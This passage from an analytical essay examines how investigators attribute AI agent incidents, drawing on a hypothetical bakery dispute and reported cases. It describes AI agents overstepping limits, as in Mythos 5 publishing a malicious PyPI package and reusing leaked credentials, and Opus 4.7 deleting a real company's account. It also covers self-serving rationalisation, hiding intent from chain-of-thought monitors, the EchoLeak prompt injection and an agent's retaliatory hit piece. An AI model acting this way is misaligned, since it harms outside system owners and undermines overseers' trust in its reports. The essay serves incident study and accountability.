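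The evidence that lasts longest is also the hardest for a victim to reach, because the weights and training data usually stay with the developer. The context window, which shows exactly what the model read, is soon lost unless the vendor arranged beforehand to save it, so a victim who investigates late may have neither kind of evidence. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call this mismatch between durability and access an inversion. It makes some explanations harder to establish than others. The bakery can find out from the prompt whether the employee asked for the deletion, but it may well need the model's weights to show that training gave the model a tendency to override limits.

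Even with access to a model, the bakery's expert might examine the wrong one. Developers can update a model without telling the companies that use it, and a version name in a log is only as reliable as the company that wrote it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose model version attestation, a verifiable, timestamped record that ties a piece of behaviour to the exact model, configuration and documents in use at the time. The provider could, for example, sign digital fingerprints of those files during each run, so that anyone could later check whether a preserved copy matched.

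Attestation would stop the vendor from testing an improved model and then announcing that it could not reproduce the deletion. Even the original model might not delete the files again, because models often produce different outputs from the same input. The EU's logging duties push companies to keep better records, but they do not define attestation.

### What an incident report should contain

Public reports of AI incidents usually leave out the records an expert needs. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) suggests what companies should include, drawing on accident investigation in aviation and other industries. It looks for causes in the system's design and training, in the circumstances of the task, and in the agent's observable errors, such as overlooking a message or misunderstanding a request.

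They want every report to give the exact model and system version, with links to any public documentation. It should also include settings such as the temperature, which controls how much the output varies, and the random seed, a number that can help reproduce a run. For each tool, the report should include the version, what the tool lets the agent do, what access it requires, and the instructions for using it. Prompts and other activity logs often contain private information, so a report might include only a redacted version.

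Ezell and colleagues also want developers and vendors to keep fuller records for investigators who ask for them. These would include the complete inputs and outputs of the model and every other component, with timestamps and anonymised identifiers for users and sessions. They would also include a log of changes to the model and the software around it, and each tool's state before, during and after the agent used it. The record of the tool's state could decide the bakery's case, because if somebody corrected the bakery's account status on Monday, a check on Tuesday would suggest that the lookup tool had worked all along.

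Privacy and cost limit how long companies keep this material. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default but could keep them for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies. Some approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI could arrange for the companies to store nothing. Such policies are reasonable on privacy grounds but can skew the evidence. If a monitoring system flags a hacker's session, the record may be kept for two years, while the record of an innocent request that went wrong may be deleted within a month. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs for longer when agents do riskier work, such as handling money, even if nobody has reported a problem. This would clearly apply to the accounting firm's agent.

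### How investigators attributed three real cases

Anthropic had unusually good access when it investigated a hacking campaign in 2025. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes it as misuse of Anthropic's model Claude. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that tried to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Claude carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the work by itself.

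That percentage does not make the campaign a case of misalignment, because the operators wanted the break-ins and used Claude to attempt them, however much of the work they delegated. But their prompts might have looked innocent on their own, because the operators claimed to be a cybersecurity firm doing defensive tests. An investigator would have to compare the prompts with the account records and the targets to expose the cover story, since a genuine security firm would have its clients' permission. Claude's acceptance of the story was arguably a contributing cause, and a victim might ask whether Anthropic's safeguards should have caught it sooner.

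Account records help because they connect sessions that look harmless on their own. In a later study, Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Outsiders cannot easily check such findings. Critics of the espionage report complained that it contained no network addresses, file fingerprints or log extracts that other security teams could use to confirm the attribution.

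Transluce, an AI research lab, had no access to the company's private records. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, searched the public records of a website-scanning service that agents had used to get around restrictions on their internet access. They found that in May and June 2026 agents had probed three data providers for security weaknesses: a University of New Mexico digital library, the statistics site Data USA, and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. None of the attempts appears to have succeeded, although the public records were incomplete.

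They linked the Data USA and Australian attempts to a group of agents that OpenAI had already confirmed as its own, because the targets, methods and timing matched. The link between those agents and OpenAI had also begun with circumstantial evidence. The agents had made thousands of edits to DseWiki, a German website for software developers. SiliconANGLE reported that two of them called themselves "OpenAIResearcher" and "OAIResearchMar26", and that much of the traffic came from Microsoft's Azure cloud, which OpenAI uses heavily. But anyone can choose such a name, and many other companies use Azure. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed its involvement only after Reuters had published the story.

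The Australian attribution gained support on the day Transluce published, when Australia's prime minister announced that OpenAI agents had infiltrated several government websites and OpenAI acknowledged its involvement. Victims often depend on this kind of confirmation, and Hugging Face went several days without it before OpenAI recognised the intruder as its own.

A week later, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* that the agents had probably been asked to answer a question from DeepSearchQA, a Google test of web research. On 17 June, agents had sent more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education website, including one crude and unsuccessful hacking attempt. The data on the site matched the question, which was about school counsellors and race-related bullying in four states. More than 10,000 of the requests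 carried a tag beginning with "oai", and 99.6 per cent of those used search settings that fitted the question.

This is good evidence against misuse by whoever set the task, since a person who wants a figure from public school statistics has no obvious reason to order a break-in. But the records don't include the system prompt, which might have contained an instruction to find the answer by any available means. Cable and colleagues also could not explain a burst of odd requests just before the hacking attempt, because they had not seen the agents' reasoning.

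They were more cautious about Canada, where 13 of 899 requests to the national library and archives carried attempted attacks. They did not confidently attribute this activity to OpenAI, although the methods resembled those of its agents. Later cases support that caution. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* lists one from October 2026 in which MiniMax, GLM and Grok models tried to get around website restrictions during benchmark tests, and another in which neither the model nor the operator is known. If agents from several developers use similar workarounds, a similar method is weak evidence of who ran them.

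The third case concerns matplotlib, a popular Python charting library. In February 2026 an agent submitted code to the project, and Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer, rejected it. The agent then published a blog post attacking him. In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh described the agent's conduct as autonomous and misaligned. Daniel Feenberg, a reader of Schneier on Security's *Malicious AI* (2026), objected that without seeing the prompt, nobody could know that the agent had acted autonomously.

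Feenberg had a point, because Shambaugh could not tell from outside whether the operator had ordered the attack, had set the agent up in a way that encouraged it, or had been as surprised as he was. The operator later came forward anonymously and described the agent as a social experiment. According to Jonas' Corner, a personal blog, the file that defined the agent's personality gave it aggressive traits but contained no instruction to do harm.

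The operator's account is hard to verify. Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026) reported that the agent had switched between models from several providers, so no single company had seen everything it did, and that the operator had deleted the machine it ran on. Each provider might still have had part of the record, but someone would have had to identify the accounts and combine the logs before they expired. An operator who had ordered the attack would also have had a reason to deny it. Lemieux and Abouzeid rated their confidence as low on both whether an autonomous agent had acted and why.

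Even if the operator's account is true, the case doesn't fit a single label. The personality file would count as a faulty setting, and the operator may have been careless to let such an agent publish without review. But giving an agent a combative personality is different from instructing it to attack a named person, so the model's training may also have contributed.

### When the instruction was innocent

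Even a complete log may not explain why a model went beyond an innocent request. Ezell and colleagues discuss EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's office assistant Copilot that security researchers reported and Microsoft fixed in 2025. An attacker could hide instructions in an email that made Copilot reveal confidential information without the user doing anything. Copilot may have failed to distinguish the hidden command from the user's request, or it may have identified the command as malicious and complied anyway. A log of the email and the reply would look the same in both cases.

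The bakery's expert could face the same problem. Suppose the transcript shows a request for routine housekeeping, no hidden commands, a correct reading from the lookup tool, a rule against deleting anything without written approval, and then the delete command. The employee, an outside attacker and a broken tool are no longer plausible causes. But ruling them out does not prove misalignment, because the model may have misread the rule or taken the housekeeping request as approval. It may also have learned in training to finish jobs even when that means breaking a rule.

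If the agent had restated the rule in a note, a simple oversight would be a less likely explanation for the deletion. But the model generated that note too, and the log is not enough to determine whether the reasoning in it caused the deletion.

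## What the model says about its reasons, and what its internals show

An investigator can check whether an agent's written reasoning explains what it did by comparing that reasoning with the evidence the agent had, questioning the model afterwards, or examining the numbers inside it. Anthropic used all three methods after an incident involving its model Claude Mythos 5, and withdrew an explanation it had published about six weeks earlier.

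The model was taking part in a capture-the-flag exercise, a security test in which it had to break into a target machine and find hidden information. The target company was fictional. According to its prompt, the model had no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which had built the exercise. The model read a document suggesting that the target would install a certain software package, which did not yet exist. It decided to publish a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public site that supplies most Python software.

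Opening a PyPI account took the model hundreds of actions, including looking for money to pay for a phone number. After it published the package, 15 real systems installed it, probably all belonging to security companies that check new software. One of these systems exposed its login details, and the model used them to enter that company's database. PyPI removed the package within an hour.

Whether this was only an accident or also misalignment depends largely on whether the model honestly took the network for a simulation.

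### How Anthropic changed its explanation

The first explanation came from Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026), which stated that the model believed PyPI was part of the simulation and put the incident closer to operational failure than to misalignment. The evidence for this belief was the model's own reasoning. Early in the run, the model wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then decided that the internet was fake, partly because it did not recognise the authorities behind the sites' security certificates, which were genuine, and partly because the clocks showed 2026, which was the correct year. When security scanners began installing the package, the model took them for scripted characters in the exercise.

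A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) named two alignment problems, motivated reasoning and recklessness, but left open whether the models had knowingly disregarded signs that the systems were real. It also described the exercise as a contributing factor, since the prompt's false statement about internet access may have led the model to doubt what it saw.

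On 9 September Anthropic withdrew the July claim. It regretted making "such strong claims about what Claude believed" based on what the model had written. The company now thought the model had interpreted evidence selectively, in ways that justified what it was doing, and had kept pursuing its task even when this could cause harm.

Anthropic published its first statement in July, within a week of finding the incidents. The transcript was the same in September, but by then Anthropic had read the reasoning more closely and run experiments. A court that received only the transcript and the July statement would have had little reason to doubt the model's account of itself.

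### How far written reasoning can be trusted

A model's chain of thought is the reasoning it writes before it answers or acts. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reports the factors that drove the output. They often test this by asking a question twice, the second time with a hint that points to one answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful chain of thought would mention the hint.

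Many of the reasons models give for their answers do not reflect what produced those answers. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes an early experiment by Turpin and colleagues, who reordered the answer options to favour one of them. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked the favoured option, never mentioned the order, and wrote detailed arguments for wrong answers. Accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent. Newer models trained to reason at length give more faithful explanations, but *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a finding by Chen and colleagues that such models mention relying on a hint less than 20 per cent of the time.

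Written reasoning still has some value despite these experiments. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) notes that it tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform the task, although a model may keep reasoning long after it has settled on an answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) likewise treats faithfulness as varying with the task, and adds that a chain of thought can appear faithful while leaving out a key factor.

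This suggests trusting some parts of the Mythos 5 transcript more than others. The model could hardly have carried a plan through hundreds of steps without writing it down, so its notes about the plan are probably a good guide to what it was trying to do. But it did not need to state that the internet was simulated in order to open an account or publish a package. That statement presented these actions as acceptable, and a model could add such a sentence without it affecting what the model did.

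Training can make the problem worse. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) argues that developers reward models for giving reasons that people find acceptable, so models become good at producing such reasons whatever happened inside them. It also cites an experiment in which researchers used one model to check another's chain of thought for cheating. Under too much training pressure, the monitored model learned to cheat while hiding its intent. Developers therefore try not to train on the chain of thought, but Anthropic disclosed in August that it had accidentally done so in a fraction of its training runs. That does not prove that Mythos 5 learned to hide anything, but a court asked to rely on a model's written reasons should find out whether the developer trained on them.

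A persuasive chain of thought can also mislead whoever reads it. One of Anthropic's monitors, a model that reviews transcripts after the event, flagged about 1 per cent of the actions in the Mythos 5 run. When researchers removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, tool calls and results, it flagged about 50 per cent. A human expert who reads the transcript from the beginning may be persuaded in the same way, so it would be sensible to have a second expert read it without the reasoning.

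### The same evidence, seen out of context

To test whether Mythos 5 could have recognised the real internet, Anthropic researchers showed each tool output from the run, by itself, to a separate copy of the model and asked whether it was evidence of a real or a simulated system. The copies read 79 per cent of the outputs as coming from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly read only three outputs, about 1 per cent, that way. It had attributed 72 per cent to the simulation and had not addressed whether the other 27 per cent were real or simulated.

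This result rules out one innocent explanation, that the model couldn't tell the difference, but it doesn't show that the whole gap is bias. The copies had not read the prompt, and someone told to expect a fire drill will reasonably interpret an alarm differently from someone who wasn't. The copies were also answering a direct question that nobody asked the model during the run, but this explains little of the gap, because the share stays below 2 per cent even without the outputs on which the model took no position.

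The length of the supposed drill weakens that defence. Over nearly 1,900 actions, the model never systematically tested whether the internet was real, even while looking for money and phone numbers that an exercise was unlikely to require. In a separate incident, an unreleased Anthropic research model did run tests, and deliberated for about 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words) before wrongly concluding that it was inside a replica of the internet. It had read 31 per cent of the evidence as real, compared with 66 per cent for copies that saw each piece alone. That figure covers only the period when the model was debating the question, so the two models are not strictly comparable. Still, an honest mistake is a more plausible explanation for a model that tests its assumption and gets the answer wrong than for one that never tests it.

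### Questioning the model afterwards

An investigator can also stop a transcript at a chosen point, insert a question as if a person had interrupted, and collect many answers. Anthropic used this method to ask Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems.

Shortly after the model committed to publishing the package, at around action 70, about 88 per cent of its answers acknowledged a possible effect on the real world. The figure fell to about 15 per cent by action 250 and was close to zero when the model published the package, at around action 1,400. Nothing had happened in between to make the internet look less real. The figure later jumped to about 40 per cent after a compaction, in which the software condenses the earlier transcript. If the model's answers had followed the evidence, condensing the transcript should not have raised the figure.

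The model was most likely to admit the risk when it made the plan and least likely when it carried it out. Anthropic thinks the early peak suggests that the model knowingly took actions that might do harm. A victim's lawyer could use that peak to argue that the model had recognised the danger from the start, but the developer's lawyer could use the later drop to argue that it had sincerely forgotten the danger by the time anyone was hurt.

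Admissions of possible harm also rose from 13 to 27 per cent when researchers described the question as a private note that the operators would not read. The evidence about the network was the same in both versions, and an honest report of a belief should not depend on who will read it, so Anthropic suspects that the model suppresses its concerns when it communicates with people. The promise of privacy may instead have acted as a cue, by implying that there was something to confess. Even in private, nearly three-quarters of the answers admitted nothing. Anthropic also compared answers given just after dangerous actions with answers given after harmless ones, but the difference, 13 against 17 per cent, is too small to show much.

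When the model admitted some chance of harm, researchers asked why it was going ahead. In 56 per cent of these cases it withdrew the admission and insisted that everything was simulated. It stopped or scaled back its actions in only 7 per cent. In one exchange, it first put the chance that its target was real at 5 per cent. When challenged, it called the figure a lazy hedge and cut it to 1 or 2 per cent at most.

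Anthropic points out that the two answers cannot both be honest reports of one belief, because the challenge contained no new information about the network. One possible explanation is that the model lied, as we would suspect of a person who changed their story this way under questioning. Another is that it answers each question in the way the question invites, giving a cautious-sounding probability when asked for one and a justification when asked to justify itself. In that case, neither answer reports a belief or is good evidence of what the model took to be true during the run.

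The wording of questions therefore limits what questioning can establish. Anthropic found that "What's going on?" often drew a different response from "Are you connected to the real internet?" Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, provides a clearer example. It had attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target. It said in 89 per cent of its answers that the company was real, so its excuse could not be that the target was simulated. When researchers asked whether it was authorised to access the system, it said yes 75 per cent of the time. When they then asked who had given permission and whether that covered a real company's live system, it said every time that it had no such permission.

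That second question is leading, because it practically contains the answer. Anthropic also asked the research model a leading question, by first describing how the model had explained away inconvenient evidence and then asking whether this was biased. The model conceded some bias in every answer, and in 28 per cent of them it went on to conclude that the internet was real after all. These concessions may be correct, but they are weak evidence of what the model thought beforehand, because models readily agree with a well-argued suggestion.

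If the bakery's dispute reached this stage, the developer could ask the office agent "Did you think the deletion was permitted?" and the bakery could ask "Who gave you written approval?" Each side might get the answer it wanted from the same model and the same transcript. A court should insist on seeing every question a party tried and how often the model gave each answer, and should give almost no weight to a single quoted reply. Comparisons between two wordings are more reliable than the percentages themselves, because Anthropic used other models to grade the answers, and a slightly too strict grader would affect both wordings in much the same way.

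### Reading the activations

If a model's statements are unreliable, its internal state may be more informative. At every token, a language model represents the text so far in long lists of numbers called activations. *Catching rationalization in the act* (Mirtaheri and Belkin, 2026) tested whether activations contain information that the chain of thought leaves out.

Researchers gave three small open models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. They classed an answer as motivated if the model chose the hinted option but had chosen differently without the hint, much like the but-for test in law. They excluded responses that openly mentioned the hint and trained a probe to recognise motivated answers from the models' activations. Before a model had written any reasoning, the probe could predict motivated answers about as well as another language model that read the whole chain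 of thought. Once the reasoning was complete, the probe did better than the other language model.

Mirtaheri and Belkin could run thousands of questions with and without the hint, so they knew which answers the hint had changed and could train the probe on them. Nobody has thousands of package incidents labelled "believed it" or "did not believe it", so Anthropic used two tools that do not need such labels.

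A natural language autoencoder turns an activation, a list of numbers from inside a model, into a paragraph of English. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses two language models. The first receives the activation and writes a description of it. The second receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training adjusts both models to minimise the average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖², the squared distance between the original activation *h* and the rebuilt one *ĥ*. The versions in the paper recover 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the activations, so the descriptions must carry a lot of information about the originals.

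This procedure doesn't directly reward the description for being true, and the tool often confabulates. For a text about a historical dynasty, it may name a king the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes are more reliable than details, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs across neighbouring tokens. But they could check this only for claims about the text, which anyone can read, and not for claims about what a model believes.

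The researchers did find indirect ways to test the tool. Models sometimes suspect that they are being tested without writing so, and the researchers changed conditions that should make this suspicion stronger or weaker. The tool detected signs of suspicion more often in tests than in ordinary use, and generally less often when a test was made more realistic. This shows that the signal moves in the right direction, but not how strongly a model believes it is being tested, so a signal in 20 per cent of transcripts does not mean that the model assigns a 20 per cent chance to being tested.

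Independent evidence sometimes confirms an explanation that the tool suggests. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally answered English questions in Russian, and the tool's descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a Russian speaker. Researchers then found faulty training examples that paired questions translated into English with answers left in the original language. This is a good way to use the tool in an investigation, with investigators taking an explanation from it and then looking for records that support it.

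The other tool, the template lens, is simpler. It measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation just before a particular word in a large collection of text. A high score for "perhaps" means the model's internal state is like the one that usually precedes "perhaps", even if the model writes something else. The lens gives one score per word and cannot show what the uncertainty is about.

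### What the two tools found in Mythos 5

Anthropic applied the template lens to sentences in which Mythos 5 had described its environment as simulated. The model had written no hedging words in these sentences, but the lens detected words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6 per cent of token positions, compared with 8.2 per cent in a matched set of other text. The difference is in the direction one would expect if the model had unspoken doubts, but it is only 3.4 percentage points.

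In its reasoning for 234 actions, the model explicitly called the setting simulated. For 44 of these (19 per cent), the autoencoder's descriptions indicated that something was real, even though the surrounding text contained no such word for it to copy. In one case, the model wrote that it was at a simulated payment page, while the autoencoder described a real one.

This evidence is limited, since the tool found no such signal in the other 190 actions. "Real" may also sometimes mean only that a connection works or a page has loaded, which would be true in a good simulation as well. Measuring how often the tool reports "real" by mistake would require running it on a similar exercise in a simulated network.

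Anthropic also applied the autoencoder to follow-up answers in which the model had called its actions harmless and its environment simulated. In 103 of 2,430 answers, about 4 per cent, the descriptions repeatedly suggested rationalisation, with phrases such as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic offers a benign explanation, which is that the model was writing an argument that its situation was simulated, and it would probably have continued, so the tool may simply have summarised the text. This explanation fits the 44 actions less well, because there the description contradicted what the model was writing.

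Anthropic said the internal evidence was inconclusive on its own and only weakly suggested that the model's statements did not fully reflect its internal state. It trusts the chain of thought and the follow-up answers more, mainly because researchers have more experience interpreting them. It also found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading. This caution seems right, because the out-of-context test gives a much better reason to reject the July account than either interpretability tool does.

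Other parties would struggle to check the internal evidence. Anthropic published the transcript, so anyone can study the reasoning, but reading activations requires the model's weights. The autoencoder is also slow, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical for more than about 10,000 tokens of a single transcript. For longer transcripts, somebody has to choose which passages to examine. If that person works for a likely defendant, the other side will want to know how they chose the passages.

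### Can a court ask what a model knew?

What people knew matters a great deal in law, but there is no settled legal way to assess what software knew. Nobody can sue a model, and American agency law does not treat a computer program as an agent whose knowledge counts as its owner's. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal had to decide whose knowledge mattered after trading programs made contracts at absurd prices. The majority looked at the programmer's state of mind, because the program only did what it had been programmed to do. That approach is hard to apply to Mythos 5, since no programmer wrote a rule about when to treat the internet as fake.

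Even a firm finding that the model "knew" would not prove that Anthropic intended a break-in at a security company. Other words in the investigation are just as easy to misread. Lawyers usually call people reckless when they knowingly take a serious risk, whereas Anthropic uses "recklessness" for a model's tendency to keep pursuing a task despite possible harm. In the Camry case, the Oklahoma jury applied "reckless disregard" to Toyota, not to the car. Anthropic also calls the faulty configuration the "proximate cause" of the incidents, apparently meaning the immediate trigger, but a court could decide that the model's conduct was also a proximate cause.

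Juries infer people's beliefs from their conduct because they can't observe beliefs directly, but the same inference may fail for a model. A juror might reason that anyone who hunts for money to buy a phone number must realise that the exercise has gone wrong. That reasoning relies on long experience of how people's beliefs, words and actions fit together. Nobody has comparable experience with a model whose answers change when the software shortens its transcript.

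A court can often avoid the problem by asking about checkable facts. One is what information the model had, because Shah and colleagues' test for misalignment depends on what the system could have predicted. The 79 per cent result comes close to meeting that test, though it doesn't establish what the model believed. In a product liability claim, the model's belief may hardly matter, because a model that mistakes the real internet for a simulation after hundreds of contrary signs may be just as defective as one that recognises the real internet and carries on.

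What people at the company knew is also useful evidence. Anthropic acknowledged that it had described milder forms of both behaviours in the documents it publishes with its models. One earlier model, for example, had used its access to search for other users' credentials. People wrote these statements before the disclosure, and the statements bear directly on whether the developer could have foreseen the harm. They would probably help a victim's lawyer more than any reading of the model's activations.

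The bakery's expert should be equally careful with words. Suppose copies of the office agent's model are given only the approval rule and the employee's request, and in 90 of 100 trials their output identifies the deletion as forbidden. The expert can then tell the court that the agent had the rule, had restated it, and could normally apply it. The expert should avoid saying "the agent knew it was forbidden", because that invites the court to treat the agent as a dishonest employee, which the trials don't support.

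These facts still would not establish whether the agent's reading of the rule affected what it did. In Anthropic's replays of the package incident, clearer signs of a real network often changed what Mythos 5 wrote without changing what it did. The expert would have to change the rule and run the office agent again to find out whether the same was true of it.

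## Rerunning an incident with one fact changed

Investigators can test what caused an agent's action by running the model again from the middle of the incident, a method called resampling. They choose a point in the transcript shortly before the harmful act, change one fact in the text that the model will read, and let the model continue many times. They do the same with the unchanged transcript and compare how often the harmful act follows:

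Effect = P(harmful act | fact changed) − P(harmful act | original)

The vertical bar means "given". A result near zero means the fact made little difference to the rate, and a large negative number means changing it prevented much of the harm.

Suppose the bakery's expert restarts the office agent just after it has looked up the client's account. In 100 runs with the original transcript, the agent deletes the records 60 times. The expert then adds a line to its instructions stating that nobody has approved any deletions this month, and the agent deletes the records in only 15 of 100 runs. This drop of 45 percentage points suggests the agent had mistaken the housekeeping request for approval. If it had still deleted the records about 60 times, confusion about approval would be a poor explanation.

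Rerunning the incident with one fact changed comes close to the law's but-for test, but that test concerns one deletion on one Friday, and resampling gives only the rate of deletions across runs. A model's output is partly random, so the same transcript can lead to a deletion in one run and not in the next. If the vendor had recorded the random seed, the expert might be able to reproduce Friday's run exactly. But once the expert changes the text, the same seed can produce quite different words, so it can't show what the agent would have done that day.

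If the extra line had been present in the first 100 runs, the agent would have deleted the records about 15 times instead of 60, so at least 45 of the 60 deletions (75 per cent) would not have happened. On those figures, the missing line was more likely than not a but-for cause. Any change that cuts the rate by more than half meets the civil standard, provided that the reruns reproduce Friday's conditions well enough. The bakery would still have to show that somebody had a duty to supply the line.

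An expert can try several changes, because different explanations predict different results.

| Explanation | Change that should greatly reduce the harm | Result that counts against the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken belief | Clear evidence that the target is real | The model accepts that the target is real and acts anyway |
| Unclear authority | A notice that nobody has given permission | The model reads the notice and carries on |
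| Faulty task | A task it can finish, or a permitted way to give up | The model does the same when it could finish or leave |
| Indifference to harm | Only a direct prohibition, if anything | Evidence of harm is enough to stop it |

"Indifference" here describes a pattern of behaviour, not a feeling. Several of these explanations can be true of one incident.

### A real company with the wrong name

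Anthropic resampled three of the four incidents in which its models broke into real systems during security exercises. The same partner had built all the exercises, and none of the prompts specified which systems the model was allowed to attack.

In one exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 had to break into a fictional company's chat application and find the name of one user. After about 1,800 actions without success, it searched for anything else that belonged to the company and found a real business with a nearly identical name. It downloaded the email addresses of that business's users, read their data and chat histories, and deleted an account. It stopped when it lost access. The model attacked the same business in four separate runs of the exercise.

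When asked, the model usually said that the business was real and that it had permission. It was less confident when asked an open-ended question about what the system was. On average, it put the chance that the organisers had arranged access to a real company at 47 per cent, and the chance that the company had nothing to do with the exercise at 25 per cent. But in reruns of key moments, it raised ownership or permission only 1.5 per cent of the time.

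When researchers reran the unmodified transcript, the model acted against the real site in 69 per cent of runs. In about 48 per cent it only read pages or data, and in about 21 per cent it did something more serious, such as changing data or trying to get around a login. The researchers then made three changes:

| Change to the transcript | Runs with action against the site |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
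| A registration record showing a business several years old | 67% |
| A banner on the site stating that access is not permitted | 23% |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

With the banner in place, nearly all the remaining activity was reading. The banner would have prevented at least 46 of every 69 attacks, or two-thirds. The registration record would have prevented at most 33 of every 69, and probably far fewer, because the model attacked in 67 per cent of the runs that included it and held back in only 33 per cent. The published percentages fit 48 runs of each version. If that was the number, the difference between 69 and 67 per cent is one run.

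This pattern points to unclear authority as a cause. More proof that the business was real made no difference, because the model already treated it as real, but a statement about permission had a large effect. The business had no duty to post a banner, since nobody has to warn strangers not to break in. Whoever wrote the exercise could have stated its limits in a sentence. The model also contributed, because it came across a live system with 433 users and hardly ever checked whose it was.

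### Tasks that the model could not finish or leave

The second incident involved an unreleased research model. The exercise's target machine was set to run for 24 hours, and it shut down while the model was still working. The model went looking for it and reached the public internet, which it mistook for a replica. It scanned the addresses around its old target and assumed the systems it found there were other competitors' targets, but they belonged to outsiders. The model used access tokens and passwords to break in, downloaded files and installed a remote-control script. Several hundred actions later, it recognised the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and stopped.

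The model stopped in the original incident, but when researchers restarted it at that point and let it take up to ten actions, it backed off in 5.5 per cent of runs. When they replaced the real company name with a made-up one, it never backed off. The real name therefore mattered, but the model rarely stopped even when it was present. Someone who read only the original transcript would probably give the model too much credit for stopping.

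Researchers also tried prefilling, which means writing the first words of the model's reasoning for it. The model never backed off when they wrote that the internet was simulated, and always did when they wrote that the company was real. A neutral opening raised the rate of backing off from 5.5 to 14 per cent, so interrupting the model's reasoning may account for some of the change. The fairer baseline for the real-company prefill is therefore 14 per cent, which leaves an effect of 86 percentage points.

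These results support mistaken belief as a cause, but a prefill shows only what the model does once it has a belief, not how easily it would form that belief. When researchers replayed the period in which the model had tested the internet, it decided 75 per cent of the time that the internet was simulated. When they showed it only unambiguous evidence that the internet was real, in every run it left the real systems alone and looked for another target that might be simulated.

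How much harm a 5.5 per cent stopping rate allows depends on whether the model's chances to stop are independent, which the experiment could not measure. If each set of ten actions gave the model an independent chance to stop, it would stop within 100 actions about 43 per cent of the time (1 − 0.945¹⁰). If whatever kept it going through the first set also kept it going through later ones, it might never stop. Anthropic does not know which case is closer to the truth.

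In the experiment most useful to a court, researchers changed the task by telling the model that if a failure in its environment made the task impossible, it could end the task with a command, give its reasons and suffer no penalty. When they restarted the model just after it had found its target dead, it quit within four turns in every run. When they restarted it later, while it was debating whether the internet was real, it quit within ten turns in 40 per cent of runs. The lack of an exit was therefore almost certainly a but-for cause of the break-ins at the earlier point. People chose the 24-hour limit and provided no exit, and a victim could challenge both decisions without any theory of what the model believed. The developer would still have to explain why a model with no exit attacked its neighbours instead of doing nothing.

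An earlier incident, from January 2026, looks even more like the result of a faulty task. A preliminary version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut itself off from its target by giving it a network address that another machine was using. The model recognised that it could no longer finish and tried to end the exercise, but a fault in Anthropic's evaluation software blocked the command. It tried seven more times, and between attempts it found an outsider's machine, took a password from a file there, gained full control, collected more credentials and read one person's private information.

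Anthropic has not resampled this incident. The obvious experiment would be to make the command work and see whether the model leaves. It very likely would, since it had already tried eight times. That would explain why the model was still running, but not why it treated a stranger's machine as a legitimate target. It never described its surroundings as simulated. It treated the systems it was attacking as part of the exercise in 87 per cent of its reasoning steps, and considered that they might belong to someone unconnected with the exercise in only 1 per cent. A rerun with a notice about permission, like the banner in the Opus 4.7 experiment, would help distinguish confusion about authority from a lack of care.

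### Evidence that changed the words but not the actions

The results for Mythos 5, the model that published a malicious software package, are harder to interpret. Researchers restarted it at action 58, when it was only exploring, and at action 67, when it was about to commit to the plan. They altered what it had just read, for example by adding genuine or fake security certificates, and let it run for five turns.

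With signs of a real network at action 67, the model wrote that its target might be real in about 88 per cent of runs, compared with about 11 per cent without them. Its rate of actions outside the exercise stayed near 45 per cent. At action 58, that rate was between about 74 and 89 per cent, and the changes again made no clear difference. In one run, the model wrote that the site looked either real or like a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

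If the model had acted only because it thought the target was fake, raising doubts about that should have made it act less. The results therefore count against the July explanation that an honest mistake caused the incident. They are weaker evidence of indifference than the jump from 11 to 88 per cent suggests, because a run counted even if the model only remarked in passing that the target might be real. When researchers ended the reruns by asking whether the model's actions might affect real people or systems, it acknowledged that they might 17 per cent of the time after signs of a real network, 10 per cent with no change and 3 per cent after signs of a fake one. The margins of error for the first two figures overlap. The added evidence may have led the model to mention a possibility that it still considered remote.

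When researchers made a blunter change, adding a line stating that the host was live on the public internet and was not a copy, the model never uploaded the package by its original route. In 22 per cent of runs it looked for a simulated place to upload it instead. The model therefore responded to some evidence, but it apparently required near-certainty before it would stop. A person who carried on until somebody removed all doubt would look seriously incautious.

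Researchers also inserted a message limiting the model to the systems named in its task. Without the message, it never stopped. It stopped in 90 per cent of runs when the message was the last thing it had read, 55 per cent when it had taken one turn since, 45 per cent after two and 40 per cent after three. Anthropic suspects that the model's own recent activity outweighs the instruction, and saw the same pattern in the Opus 4.7 and research model incidents.

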